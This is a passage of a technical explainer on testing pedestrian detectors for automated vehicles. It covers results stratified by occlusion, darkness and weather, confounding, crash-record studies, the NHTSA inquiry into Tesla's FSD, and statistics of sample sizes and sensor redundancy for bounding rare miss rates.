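Pedestrian detection benchmarks have long reported results by how much of the person is visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) lists ten detectors tested on CityPersons, which adds pedestrian labels to the Cityscapes images. The standard subset contains people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. The "heavy" subset has the same minimum height but contains people who are less visible. The table gives the log-average miss rates of four of the detectors.

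| Detector | Standard subset | Heavy occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN (2018) | 9.2% | 36.9% |
| CSP (2019) | 11.0% | 49.3% |
| APD (2020) | 8.8% | 46.6% |
| F2DNet (2022) | 8.7% | 32.6% |

A team choosing by the standard score would prefer APD to Cascade R-CNN, but APD does almost ten points worse on heavily occluded people. APD and F2DNet score almost the same on the standard subset but differ by 14 points on the heavily occluded one. These detectors are at least four years old and newer ones may well do better, but the results show that detectors can rank differently on different subsets.

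The standard subset also leaves out some of the people who matter most, such as a pedestrian directly in front of the car who is half hidden by another person. Feifel and colleagues propose a separate foreground group for clearly visible pedestrians within the vehicle's braking distance. To set the group's range, they add the distance travelled while the computer processes the image, the braking distance itself, and six metres for a margin and the length of the vehicle. At 30 km/h, with a processing time of 0.4 seconds, the range is 22 metres with a friction coefficient of 0.3, typical of a slippery road, and 16 metres with a coefficient of 0.7, closer to that of a dry road. At 50 km/h on the slippery road, it is 45 metres, beyond the 40-metre range in the pedestrian detector's requirement.

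They also sort false positives by type. A second box around a real pedestrian rarely affects the driving, but a "ghost detection", with no pedestrian near it, can make the vehicle brake unnecessarily. If ghost detections become more common in one condition, for instance because wet asphalt reflects people and lights, a total count of false positives may not show the change.

The more recent figures from Onyenweaku and colleagues come from testing YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, on KITTI, a dataset recorded on German roads. The test set has 709 labelled pedestrians. Hidden pedestrians were farther away on average, at 16.9 metres against 13.2, so distance may explain a little of the gap between 27% and 3%, but probably not much, because a person 17 metres away still fills a good part of the image.

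On 350 street scenes from Lagos, Nigeria, a detector trained on KITTI scored 0.45 in mean average precision, compared with 0.88 on KITTI's own test images. The two test sets differ in crowding, camera and labelling rules, so the drop does not measure the difficulty of Lagos streets. A detector trained on CityPersons scored 0.74 on the same 350 images, which shows that much of the KITTI detector's poor performance there came from its training data. An ODD defined only as "urban roads" would include both Lagos and Karlsruhe, where KITTI was recorded.

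### Separating darkness from what comes with it

The effects of attributes that occur together are hard to separate, a problem statisticians call confounding. At night, for example, there are fewer cars on the road and they drive faster, and pedestrians may stand at different distances or emerge more often from between parked vehicles. If a detector misses more people at night, any of these differences could be responsible.

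The next table shows how large the effect can be. The daytime miss rates are the 3% and 27% from KITTI, and everything else in the table is invented.

| Pedestrians | Share by day | Share at night | Miss rate by day | Miss rate at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 80% | 50% | 3% | 5% |
| Largely hidden | 20% | 50% | 27% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 7.8% | 20.0% |

The detector's miss rate is more than twice as high at night, mostly because a larger share of pedestrians are hidden then. If that share were the same as in the day, the night miss rate would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 35%, or 11%, and the gap would shrink from 12.2 percentage points to 3.2. Even if darkness had no effect, and the night rates for the two groups of pedestrians matched the day rates of 3% and 27%, the overall night miss rate would still be 15%.

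Matching applies the same idea to single cases. For each pedestrian at night, the engineer looks for one by day at a similar distance, with a similar part of the body visible and on a similar kind of road, then compares the misses in the matched pairs. Onyenweaku and colleagues used a coarser version, distance bands, to check a score that estimates from the image whether a pedestrian is hidden. The score might simply have reflected distance, so they tested it separately at 5–10 metres, 10–20 metres and beyond 20 metres. Within these bands, it ranked a heavily hidden pedestrian as more hidden than a visible one 89% to 93% of the time. Ranking by true distance was right only 46% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so distance did not explain the score's success. The nearest band contained only ten different heavily hidden pedestrians, which shows how quickly matching reduces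 the available data.

Regression needs fewer close matches because it fits one equation to all the data. For a detector it might be:

*log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × night + c × rain + d × distance + e × hidden + f × (night × rain)*

Here *p* is the chance of a miss, *night* and *rain* are 1 or 0, and *hidden* is the share of the body that is out of sight. The coefficient *b* measures the effect of darkness in dry weather at a fixed distance and visibility, and *f* measures any extra harm when it is both dark and raining. In the table above, darkness multiplies the odds of a miss by 1.7 for visible pedestrians and by 1.5 for hidden ones, so one coefficient would describe the effect of darkness fairly well. Regression gives an answer even where there are no data, which is its weakness. If the test set has no distant pedestrians on rainy nights, the equation extends the pattern from other conditions,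 with no warning in the output.

Neither method can adjust for people who are missing from the labels. In a very dark image, annotators may overlook the same pedestrian in a black coat that the detector missed. That pedestrian is then left out of the count, so the measured miss rate at night is too low. Labels made with the help of lidar or a thermal camera reduce this error.

A safety case should use the unadjusted 20% risk from the example, because a vehicle that drives at night encounters the hidden pedestrians as well as the darkness. The adjusted 11% is useful for deciding what to fix. It suggests that better headlights or more night images would leave most of the gap, and that the team should work on hidden pedestrians first.

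### Cameras, radar and lidar at night

The effect of a condition depends on the sensor. A camera needs ambient light or headlights, and a low sun can blind it. Lidar emits its own laser pulses, so it works in darkness, but fog droplets and snowflakes scatter the pulses and cause false echoes. Automotive radar uses waves about four millimetres long, which pass through fog with little loss. But its resolution is low, and a person reflects much less of the signal than a car does.

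On a test track, engineers can change the light and keep nearly everything else the same, which removes most of the confounding. IIHS ran a standard pedestrian test in full darkness on eight small SUVs from model years 2019 to 2022, first with high beams and then with low beams. Excluding the one radar-only vehicle, performance generally fell enough to lower a vehicle's rating from "superior" to "advanced" with high beams and to "basic" with low beams.

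The radar-only vehicle, a Volkswagen Taos, did about as well in the dark as by day, as one would expect, but it was the worst of the eight by day. The two best at night, a Toyota and a Ford, combined a camera with radar, but three others with both sensors did no better at night than the two vehicles with only cameras. Good headlights did not clearly help. With one vehicle per manufacturer, the tests can't isolate the effect of each sensor, but they show that adding radar doesn't guarantee good results at night.

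Part of the reason may be how the software combines its sensors. Suppose that on dark roads the camera misses 20% of pedestrians and the radar misses 10%, independently. If the vehicle brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, it misses only 2% but brakes for both sensors' false positives. If it brakes only when both report one, it has fewer false positives but misses 28%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a parked van can hide a child from both sensors at once. A stratified test therefore has to include the combined output, since an engineer can't work it out from separate results for each sensor.

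Night performance has improved since those tests. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports the first official ratings, in which four of 23 vehicles earned the top grade and more than half got the lowest grade or no credit. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that vehicles in track tests by the motoring organisation AAA avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025, and that high-visibility clothing had mixed effects.

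### Real and artificial weather

Real recordings in bad weather are scarce, and comparing them with clear-weather recordings reintroduces confounding, since people in the rain carry umbrellas and walk faster. Many teams instead add artificial rain, fog or snow to clear images. The two sets then match perfectly, because the same pedestrians appear in both. However, the comparison measures the effect of the artificial change, which may differ from the effect of real weather.

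Fog reduces the contrast of distant objects more than that of near ones. In a uniform fog, the share of an object's contrast that reaches the camera is *e^(−βd)*, where *d* is the distance and *β* describes the fog's density. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about 3/*β*. With a visibility of 150 metres, *β* is 0.02 per metre, so 82% of the contrast remains at 10 metres, 45% at 40 metres and 20% at 80 metres. Software that lays the same haze over the whole image might leave 50% everywhere, which would make a pedestrian at 10 metres much too hard to see and one at 80 metres too easy. A realistic simulation therefore needs the distance of every pixel.

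Other effects are harder to add to images. Rain streaks drawn over a dry street lack the reflections on the asphalt, drops on the lens and wet, darkened clothing of real rain, so a detector may do better on the artificial images than in real rain. An artificial pattern unlike anything in the training data can also cause failures that real weather would not.

Sahu and Carlan's tests with artificial fog and snow don't show how closely the effects matched real weather, because neither dataset had suitable real images for comparison. A team could check this by filming the same streets in clear weather and in real fog, adding artificial fog of the same visibility to the clear images, and testing several detectors on all three sets. If, for example, the artificial fog raises the miss rate from 3% to 10% and the real fog raises it to 18%, the simulation is too mild. It may still be useful for choosing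 between detectors if they rank in the same order as in real fog.

Onyenweaku and colleagues give a partial example from simulation, although they studied occlusion rather than weather. Their score for hidden pedestrians ranked 91% of pairs correctly on real images from KITTI and 82% in CARLA, a driving simulator, while distance alone ranked 62% and 64% correctly. The score did better than distance in both settings, but the CARLA result would have been a poor estimate of its accuracy on real images. The two tests also used different versions of the score's depth model, and CARLA supplied perfect bounding boxes, so the simulated images are only one possible cause of the difference.

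There is no general factor for converting results under artificial conditions into results under real ones. A large drop under artificial fog is a good reason to collect real fog images, but a small drop is only weak evidence that the detector is safe in fog, so the test set still needs real recordings.

### What crash records show

Crash records cover real weather and real roads, but they measure the whole vehicle, including the brakes and the driver. The IIHS study *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) used nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving vehicles from model years 2017 to 2020. It compared otherwise identical cars with and without pedestrian braking, using models on which the system was optional. One regression compared their crash rates per insured year. Another compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash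 that the system can't affect, as a measure of the cars' exposure to traffic. Both found a reduction of about a quarter, and IIHS gives the overall figure as 27%.

For nearly 650 of the crashes, Cicchino had details of the light, the speed limit and the vehicle's movement.

| Condition | Reduction in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Artificial light at dawn, dusk or night | 33% |
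| Night, no street lighting | None found |
| Speed limit up to 25 mph | 32% |
| Speed limit 30–35 mph | 34% |
| Speed limit 50 mph or more | None found |
| Vehicle turning | None found |

Only some of the 650 crashes happened in each of these conditions, so the effect in rows marked "None found" may not be exactly zero. Unlit roads are often fast roads, so the results for darkness and for 50 mph may each partly reflect the other condition. In the track tests, the same vehicles did worse in the dark when only the light changed, which suggests that darkness does harm by itself. Where no benefit was found on fast roads, the system may have detected the pedestrian, but too late for the brakes to help.

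The average is especially misleading for deaths. According to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022), more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads. Even if the one-third reduction in other conditions applied fully to fatal crashes, the system would prevent at most about 22% of all fatal pedestrian crashes.

Later studies used more data and produced smaller estimates. PARTS, a partnership of car makers and the US government, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. Its *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found that pedestrian braking reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 9%. Using the same data, its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) put the reduction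 in injury crashes at 8.5%. These figures include cyclists and people on scooters, whom some systems may not have recognised, and the two research groups studied different vehicles and years, so the lower estimates don't show that the technology got worse. However, the earlier estimate of 27% now looks like the high end of what such systems have achieved on the road.

### The US investigation of Tesla

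The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision, performs when its cameras have poor visibility. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026), up from 2.4 million.

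Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software meant to detect degraded vision and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla has since updated the software, and its own analysis suggests that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In other crashes identified from Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

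Nine crashes cannot show how much worse the system is in glare or fog, because nobody has published how many miles it drives in those conditions. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently.

In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for something close to a stratified evaluation. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requires Tesla to state the maximum distances at which the system detects objects and classifies them in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where severity varies, Tesla must give the visibility range or fog density that each figure applies to. If it has no such measurements, it must supply comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to differ. The request concentrates on conditions that a vehicle can't overcome with its own equipment. NHTSA notes that wipers and headlights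 may deal with ordinary rain and darkness, although IIHS found no benefit from pedestrian braking in the dark.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including those about individual crashes and internal tests, but not for the question about detection distances. As of early December 2026, NHTSA appears not to have closed the investigation or sought a recall.

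## How many test samples are needed to bound the error rate in a rare condition?

To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below a limit *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* independent trials with no errors. For a limit of 0.1%, that is about 3,000 trials. A rarer condition requires the same number of trials, but the tester needs more driving to collect them.

Suppose the pedestrian detector must miss fewer than 0.1% of pedestrians at night in moderate rain, a stricter limit than the 3% used so far. The right limit depends on how engineers divide the vehicle's safety target among its parts. Each trial is one encounter with a pedestrian in those conditions, and the trial fails if the detector misses the person.

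### The failure-free test

If the true miss rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance of detecting *n* pedestrians in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester wants a detector whose miss rate is at the limit to have only a small chance, *α*, of getting through without a miss. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ *α* for *n* gives:

*n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)*

With *α* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.001, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the test needs 2,995 encounters. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is very close to −3, which gives the "rule of three", *n* ≈ 3/*p*. A 1% limit requires 299 encounters and the 3% limit requires 99. Halving the limit roughly doubles the number of encounters, while raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases it by about half, from 2,995 to 4,603 for the 0.1% limit.

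The 95% confidence level means that a detector with a miss rate of 0.1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a detector that has passed has a miss rate below 0.1% also depends on how likely that was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

If one pedestrian in 200 appears at night in moderate rain, a fleet that records whatever it meets needs about 599,000 pedestrian encounters (2,995 / 0.005) to collect 2,995 in those conditions.

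### When the detector misses someone

A single miss does not have to end the test, but it makes the test longer. The exact binomial bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the miss rate at which *k* or fewer misses in *n* encounters would have a probability of only *α*:

*Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) = α*

*C(n, j)* is the number of ways to choose *j* encounters out of *n*. With *k* = 0, the equation reduces to the failure-free formula. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses this method to bound a detector's performance in separate bins of conditions, because the probability that a Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate is at least the stated confidence level. With simpler approximations, that probability can drop below the stated level when errors are rare.

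| Misses allowed | Encounters needed for a 0.1% limit | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 0.021% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 0.032% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 0.039% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 0.048% |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 2,995 encounters, sees one miss and then extends the test to 4,740, it gets two chances to pass. A detector exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

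The shortest test also often fails good detectors. One with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss. Wiesbrock therefore recommends planning for a true rate of about half the limit and controlling the risks of both passing a bad system and failing a good one. To give a detector with a 0.05% miss rate an 80% chance of passing, the team needs about 19,400 encounters, more than six times the number given by the rule of three, and can allow 12 misses.

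The earlier data requirements specify 1,000 pedestrians per combination. By the same calculation, that is enough to show that the miss rate is below the 3% limit if the detector misses no more than 20 of them. It is too few to show that the rate is below 0.1%, even if the detector misses none.

### Fifty conditions at once

With 50 strata and a 5% chance of error in each bound, two or three of the bounds could be wrong by chance. The usual remedy is the union bound, which divides the permitted error by the number of claims. For all 50 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each gets an *α* of 0.05/50, or 0.001, and needs ln(0.001) / ln(0.999), or about 6,905 failure-free encounters. This is a little more than double the previous number per stratum and brings the total to about 345,000.

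This correction is unnecessary if the team decides in advance to reject the detector when it fails in any stratum. A detector that is over the limit on rainy nights would then have to pass the rainy-night test to be accepted, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other tests there are, so 2,995 encounters per stratum are enough. The correction matters when the team publishes a bound for every stratum, or keeps only the strata that passed and drops the rest from the ODD, because some of those strata may have passed by luck.

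The all-or-nothing rule can also reject good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the maximum allowed, has a 74% chance of passing one failure-free test of 2,995 encounters. Its chance of passing 50 such tests, one per stratum, is about one in three million. A team with many strata therefore has to allow some misses in each, which requires the larger sample sizes in the table.

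### Thirty frames of one pedestrian

Cameras record video, so each encounter supplies many frames. A detector that misses a person in one frame is likely to miss them in the next, so a second frame of the same person adds little information. As a result, 100 encounters of 30 frames each provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent samples.

Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the sample needed:

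*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

Here *m* is the number of frames per encounter and *ρ* is the correlation between misses in two frames of the same encounter. With 30 frames and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 24.2, so 2,995 independent samples correspond to about 72,500 frames from 2,400 encounters. The 3,000 frames from 100 encounters are equivalent to only about 124 independent samples, which can show at best that the miss rate is below 2.4%. The formula is approximate here because it describes the variance of an average, not the probability of a run without misses. Counting each encounter as one sample is safer and requires 2,995 encounters.

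The extra frames still cost money if people label them. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) puts the cost at €0.78 to €22.50 per frame, depending on how detailed the labels are. At the lowest price, 72,500 frames cost about €56,000. Fifty strata with a joint confidence level would require 8.4 million frames, costing about €6.5 million. Automatic labelling can reduce the cost but introduces the errors described earlier.

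Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show how much the choice of unit matters on real data. They trained lidar detectors on KITTI and nuScenes, another public driving dataset, and set thresholds for rejecting uncertain detections of cars. They tested whether a threshold chosen in one condition, such as clear weather, kept the share of wrong detections within a limit in another, such as rain. Of 240 tests, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted every frame as independent, but only five did when they counted each continuous recording as one unit.

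The nuScenes validation set has 968 daytime frames labelled as rain, but they come from only 24 scenes of about 20 seconds each. If the frames were independent and contained no errors, they would show that the error rate is below 0.31%. If each scene counts as one sample, 24 error-free scenes show only that the rate is below 11.7%. Even that limit may be too low, because scenes cut from the same drive share a vehicle, a day and the weather, as Patel and Jung point out.

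They also needed separate data to choose a threshold and to test it. At a 1% limit, they needed at least 299 units to choose the threshold and another 368 to test it at a stricter error level. Choosing and testing a pedestrian detector's confidence threshold likewise requires separate data.

### Looking where the condition is

The simplest way to need less data is to send cars out on rainy nights. The team then needs 2,995 encounters instead of 599,000.

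Targeted collection requires drives that resemble the rainy nights the vehicle will encounter. The choice of drives must also not depend on how well the detector performs, so they can safely be chosen using a weather forecast but not a list of scenes that look difficult.

*Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) describes Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC), a protocol for when only a limited number of frames can be checked in detail. It selects the frames most likely to reveal dangerous failures. Hüger, of Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, asked the language model GPT-5.5 Thinking for a list of risky conditions and cut it by hand to six: night, pedestrians near vehicles that may hide them, small or distant pedestrians, blur, glare and crowds. Each condition has a weight, with vehicles that may hide pedestrians highest at 0.23 and night next at 0.19. Software tags each frame using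 image statistics and a detector's output, adds up the weights of the frame's conditions, and selects the frames with the highest totals.

The trial used 1,000 frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset and a budget of 200 frames. A frame counted as a critical failure if it had at least one of the six tags and the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it. Critical failures made up 98.5% of the frames that RISC chose, 34.0% of a random selection, and 35.0% of the frames chosen by a simple rule meant to imitate a person's choice.

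The definition of a critical failure accounts for much of this gap. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 had no tag, so they could not count as critical failures even if the detector missed something in them. The random selection scored 34.0%, close to the average of about 36.6% expected if every tagged frame contained a miss. Probably more than nine in ten tagged frames did, so picking 200 tagged frames at random would have done nearly as well as ranking them. The detector was also a very small model working on shrunken images, and it missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random selection. With a good detector, failures would be rarer and the ranking would matter more.

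Only two frames in the pool (0.2%) were taken at night. RISC selected both, but even if the detector had found everyone in them, two independent trials can show only that the failure rate is below 78%. Hüger's protocol requires the tester to report such gaps next to the results.

### From finding failures to estimating their rate

The miss rate in the frames RISC selected was 87.3%, lower than in the random selection, although RISC was meant to find failures. Three of the six tags require the detector to have found at least one person, so frames in which it found nobody were less likely to be tagged. The selection therefore underestimated the miss rate, but other tags could just as well have led to an overestimate. Hüger says the numbers measure how productive the audit was and are not unbiased estimates of performance.

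The reweighting described earlier cannot correct such a sample, because frames with low scores had no chance of being chosen. It works when every case has a known chance above zero of being chosen. Suppose a pool contains 10,000 pedestrians on rainy nights, and software flags 1,000 of them as difficult. A tester draws 500 flagged and 500 unflagged pedestrians at random and finds 50 misses among the flagged and one among the unflagged. The raw miss rate is 5.1%, but weighting each group by its share of the pool gives 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.2%, or about 1.2%.

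Importance sampling takes this idea further by generating cases from a distribution in which failures are common, then multiplying each result by the ratio of the case's real probability to its probability in the test. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, tried it on a traffic-sign classifier given images with random noise added to every pixel. Errors were so rare that 100,000 ordinary samples contained only one. They trained a second network to predict where the classifier fails and concentrated the samples there. To estimate the error rate to within 10%, they needed 418,983 samples instead of 18.2 million, a 43-fold reduction. With weaker noise and rarer errors, the reduction reached 659-fold, although in that case they calculated the ordinary sample size instead of running the ordinary test. In a simulated driving test with more frequent failures,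 the reduction was only 2.4-fold.

The method requires the real probability of every test case. Arief and colleagues knew it because they drew the added noise from a normal distribution themselves. Nobody knows the probability of a particular photograph of a rainy street. An engineer could assign probabilities to a few simulator settings, such as rain rate and walking speed, but the result would then apply only to the simulator. The method also assumes that the second network has found all the important kinds of failure. If it has missed one, the estimate will probably be too low, and the calculation may not reveal the error.

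### Using what is known before the test

The failure-free formula treats the detector as a complete unknown. A Bayesian method combines the test with earlier evidence, but when there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior belief, and few engineers could justify a complete probability distribution for a miss rate. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the failure rate meets an engineering goal *ε*, plus a lowest rate that is physically plausible. The method then considers every prior distribution consistent with those statements and uses the least favourable one. After *n* trials without a failure, that distribution puts the system either exactly at the goal or just over the limit *p*:

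*confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]*

The following table applies this to the pedestrian detector, with a goal of 0.01% and a limit of 0.1%.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Failure-free encounters for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

A strong prior reduces the 2,995 encounters by almost three quarters, but an assessor who thinks the detector is as likely as not to meet the goal needs more encounters than the classical test requires. A single miss also adds more encounters than it does in the classical test. If the lowest plausible miss rate is one in a million, the assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs about 7,700 encounters in total after one miss, compared with 4,740 in the classical test. This is because the least favourable belief after a miss is that a detector that meets the goal would almost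 never miss anyone, which makes the miss strong evidence that this detector does not meet it.

The result therefore depends on where the 90% confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing it from earlier projects, simulation, and simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. A learned detector contains no such subsystem, and good results in dry daylight are poor grounds for 90% confidence on rainy nights. Their model also assumes that test conditions match those in use. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, leaves tests that concentrate on difficult conditions to future research, so for now an assessor should apply the method within one condition at a time.

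Independence matters as much here as in the classical test. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to override a vehicle's planned movement. They let the assessor doubt that successive decisions are independent. In their example, confidence first rises as failure-free decisions accumulate, then falls towards zero. A very long run without failures can mean that the monitor is good or that conditions have been easy, and the second explanation eventually becomes more likely as the run continues.

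They also found that leaving out detail can make a cautious analysis too optimistic. After one failure, an assessor who knows whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger may need about a thousand times as many further successes as one who knows only that something went wrong. The better-informed assessor can no longer assume that both kinds of failure are about equally rare. A team that combines misses and false positives in one error count could therefore be too optimistic.

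### Borrowing from other strata

A hierarchical model is another way to use outside evidence. It treats the miss rates in different strata as draws from one distribution, estimates that distribution from all the data, and uses it as the prior for each stratum. Estimates for strata with little data depend heavily on data from the others.

Suppose the other strata suggest an average miss rate of 0.05%, and the pooling model gives this information the weight of about 2,000 encounters. If the detector then finds all 500 pedestrians in a small rainy-night sample, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.12%, compared with 0.6% without pooling. About 1,000 rainy-night encounters without a miss would be enough to reach 0.1%, because data from other conditions add the equivalent of 2,000 more.

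This is reasonable if there is no reason to expect a higher miss rate on rainy nights than elsewhere. But engineers usually single out a rare condition because they expect it to be harder. In the invented results given earlier, the detector missed 1.5% to 3% of pedestrians in three conditions and 15% on rainy nights. A pooled model with little data would pull the rainy-night estimate down towards the other three, making the detector look safer than it is. Patel and Jung's lidar data show a smaller difference between conditions. The same threshold let through about 9% wrong detections in clear weather and 17% in rain.

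Zhao and colleagues calculated how much extra testing such doubt requires when a company moves a vehicle from one city to another. They measured fatal accidents per mile, so the mileages are very large. With a 90% prior, 69 million miles without a fatality in the first city are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the vehicle is as safe as a human driver there. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the claim also holds there without further driving. If the assessor is only 99% confident, the company needs another 19 million miles in the second city, and at 80% confidence it needs 170 million. Pooling saves a lot of testing only when the assessor is nearly sure that the new condition is no harder than the old one.

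### Two sensors that fail together

Redundant sensors could reduce the number of test samples the most. If a vehicle reacts when either its camera or its radar reports a pedestrian, and the two sensors' misses are independent, a 3.16% miss rate for each sensor gives a combined miss rate of 0.1%. The team can then test each sensor separately against the 3.16% limit. If it splits the permitted 5% chance of error equally between the two tests, it needs only 115 failure-free encounters per sensor.

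Gottschalk and colleagues analysed what happens when the failures are correlated. If both sensors have a miss rate *p* and their misses have a correlation *ρ*, the chance that both miss is:

*joint miss rate = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p) ≈ p² + ρp*

When *p* is small, most of the joint miss rate comes from the term *ρp* rather than *p*². With a correlation of 0.1, two sensors that each miss 3.16% of pedestrians jointly miss 0.41%, four times the 0.1% limit. The next table shows how low each sensor's miss rate must be to keep the joint rate at 0.1%, and how many encounters are needed to demonstrate it.

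| Correlation between misses | Miss rate allowed per sensor | Failure-free encounters per sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16% | 115 |
| 0.1 | 0.92% | 398 |
| 0.6 | 0.17% | 2,214 |

At a correlation of 0.6, testing both sensors takes more encounters than the 2,995 needed for the direct test, unless the same encounters are used to test both.

For stricter error limits, even a very small correlation between two systems' failures removes most of the benefit of using both. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that proving a perception system safer than human drivers, judged by fatal accidents, would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent systems would reduce this to about 52 million. With a correlation of only 0.01, they would need 36.9 billion, because the joint failure rate cannot fall much below a hundredth of a single system's failure rate.

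They then measured correlations between the errors of small image classifiers. Two networks trained on the same images of letters or everyday objects had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate images lowered this to between 0.57 and 0.66. Changing the network structure made almost no difference. Five networks that each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle had an average correlation of about 0.25. These are toy problems, and a camera and a radar differ much more than two views of a digit, so the correlation between their errors could be lower. It could also be high where something blocks both sensors at once.

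A team that relies on a low correlation between the sensors' errors has to show that the correlation is low, and Gottschalk and colleagues found that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. For the 0.1% limit, their formula gives roughly 2,700 to 3,800 encounters recorded by both sensors, depending on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. With that many recordings, the team could instead count how often both sensors missed the same pedestrian.

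## Do good results in every condition show that the vehicle is safe?

Good results in every condition do not by themselves show that a vehicle is safe, because they describe the detector and not the vehicle. An argument that runs from a dataset to a safe vehicle needs five premises:

1. The ODD describes the conditions the vehicle will meet on the road.
2. The training and test data cover the ODD.
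3. The detector performs well enough in each stratum.
4. The test results will hold for future driving.
5. If the detector makes errors at the measured rate, the risk from the vehicle is acceptable.

Weather archives, maps and recordings from the operating area can support the claim that the ODD describes the road. The claim is wrong if the vehicle meets a hazard that nobody listed, or if the written attributes omit something that makes perception fail. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Even for an ODD that narrow, they know of no hazard search that can be called complete.

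Counts of images in each combination of attributes support the claim that the data cover the ODD. These counts are misleading if the labels are wrong or if all the images of rainy nights come from one street.

To show that the detector does well in each stratum, a team needs a separate miss rate and uncertainty interval for each. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a way to keep such estimates and update them as data arrive, and tries it on a detector tested with BDD100K images.

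| Condition | People labelled | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 34.7% |
| Clear, day | 4,242 | 35.0% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 41.9% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 77.3% |

You can't tell from the overall figure how the detector performs in fog. With only 22 people in the fog sample, the true miss rate there could be anywhere from about 55% to 92%, but even 55% is far worse than the average. A small sample can show that a detector performs badly in one condition, but it isn't enough to confirm that it performs well. If the detector had found all 22 people, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 13%.

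Tests repeated after each software change and data from vehicles in service support the claim that results will hold in future. The claim fails if the camera ages, an update changes the network or a new type of vehicle appears on the streets. Herd and colleagues suggest collecting data in "shadow mode", in which the detector processes real traffic without controlling the car. If the car estimates an 80% probability of rain, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. Someone still has to confirm that a pedestrian was present. Herd and colleagues also deliberately counted some clear-day results as fog results, and even a small number of them made the detector look noticeably better in fog.

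### From a missed object to a collision

Standards offer the least guidance on the step from detector errors to vehicle risk. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already turned the vehicle's risk target into requirements on perception.

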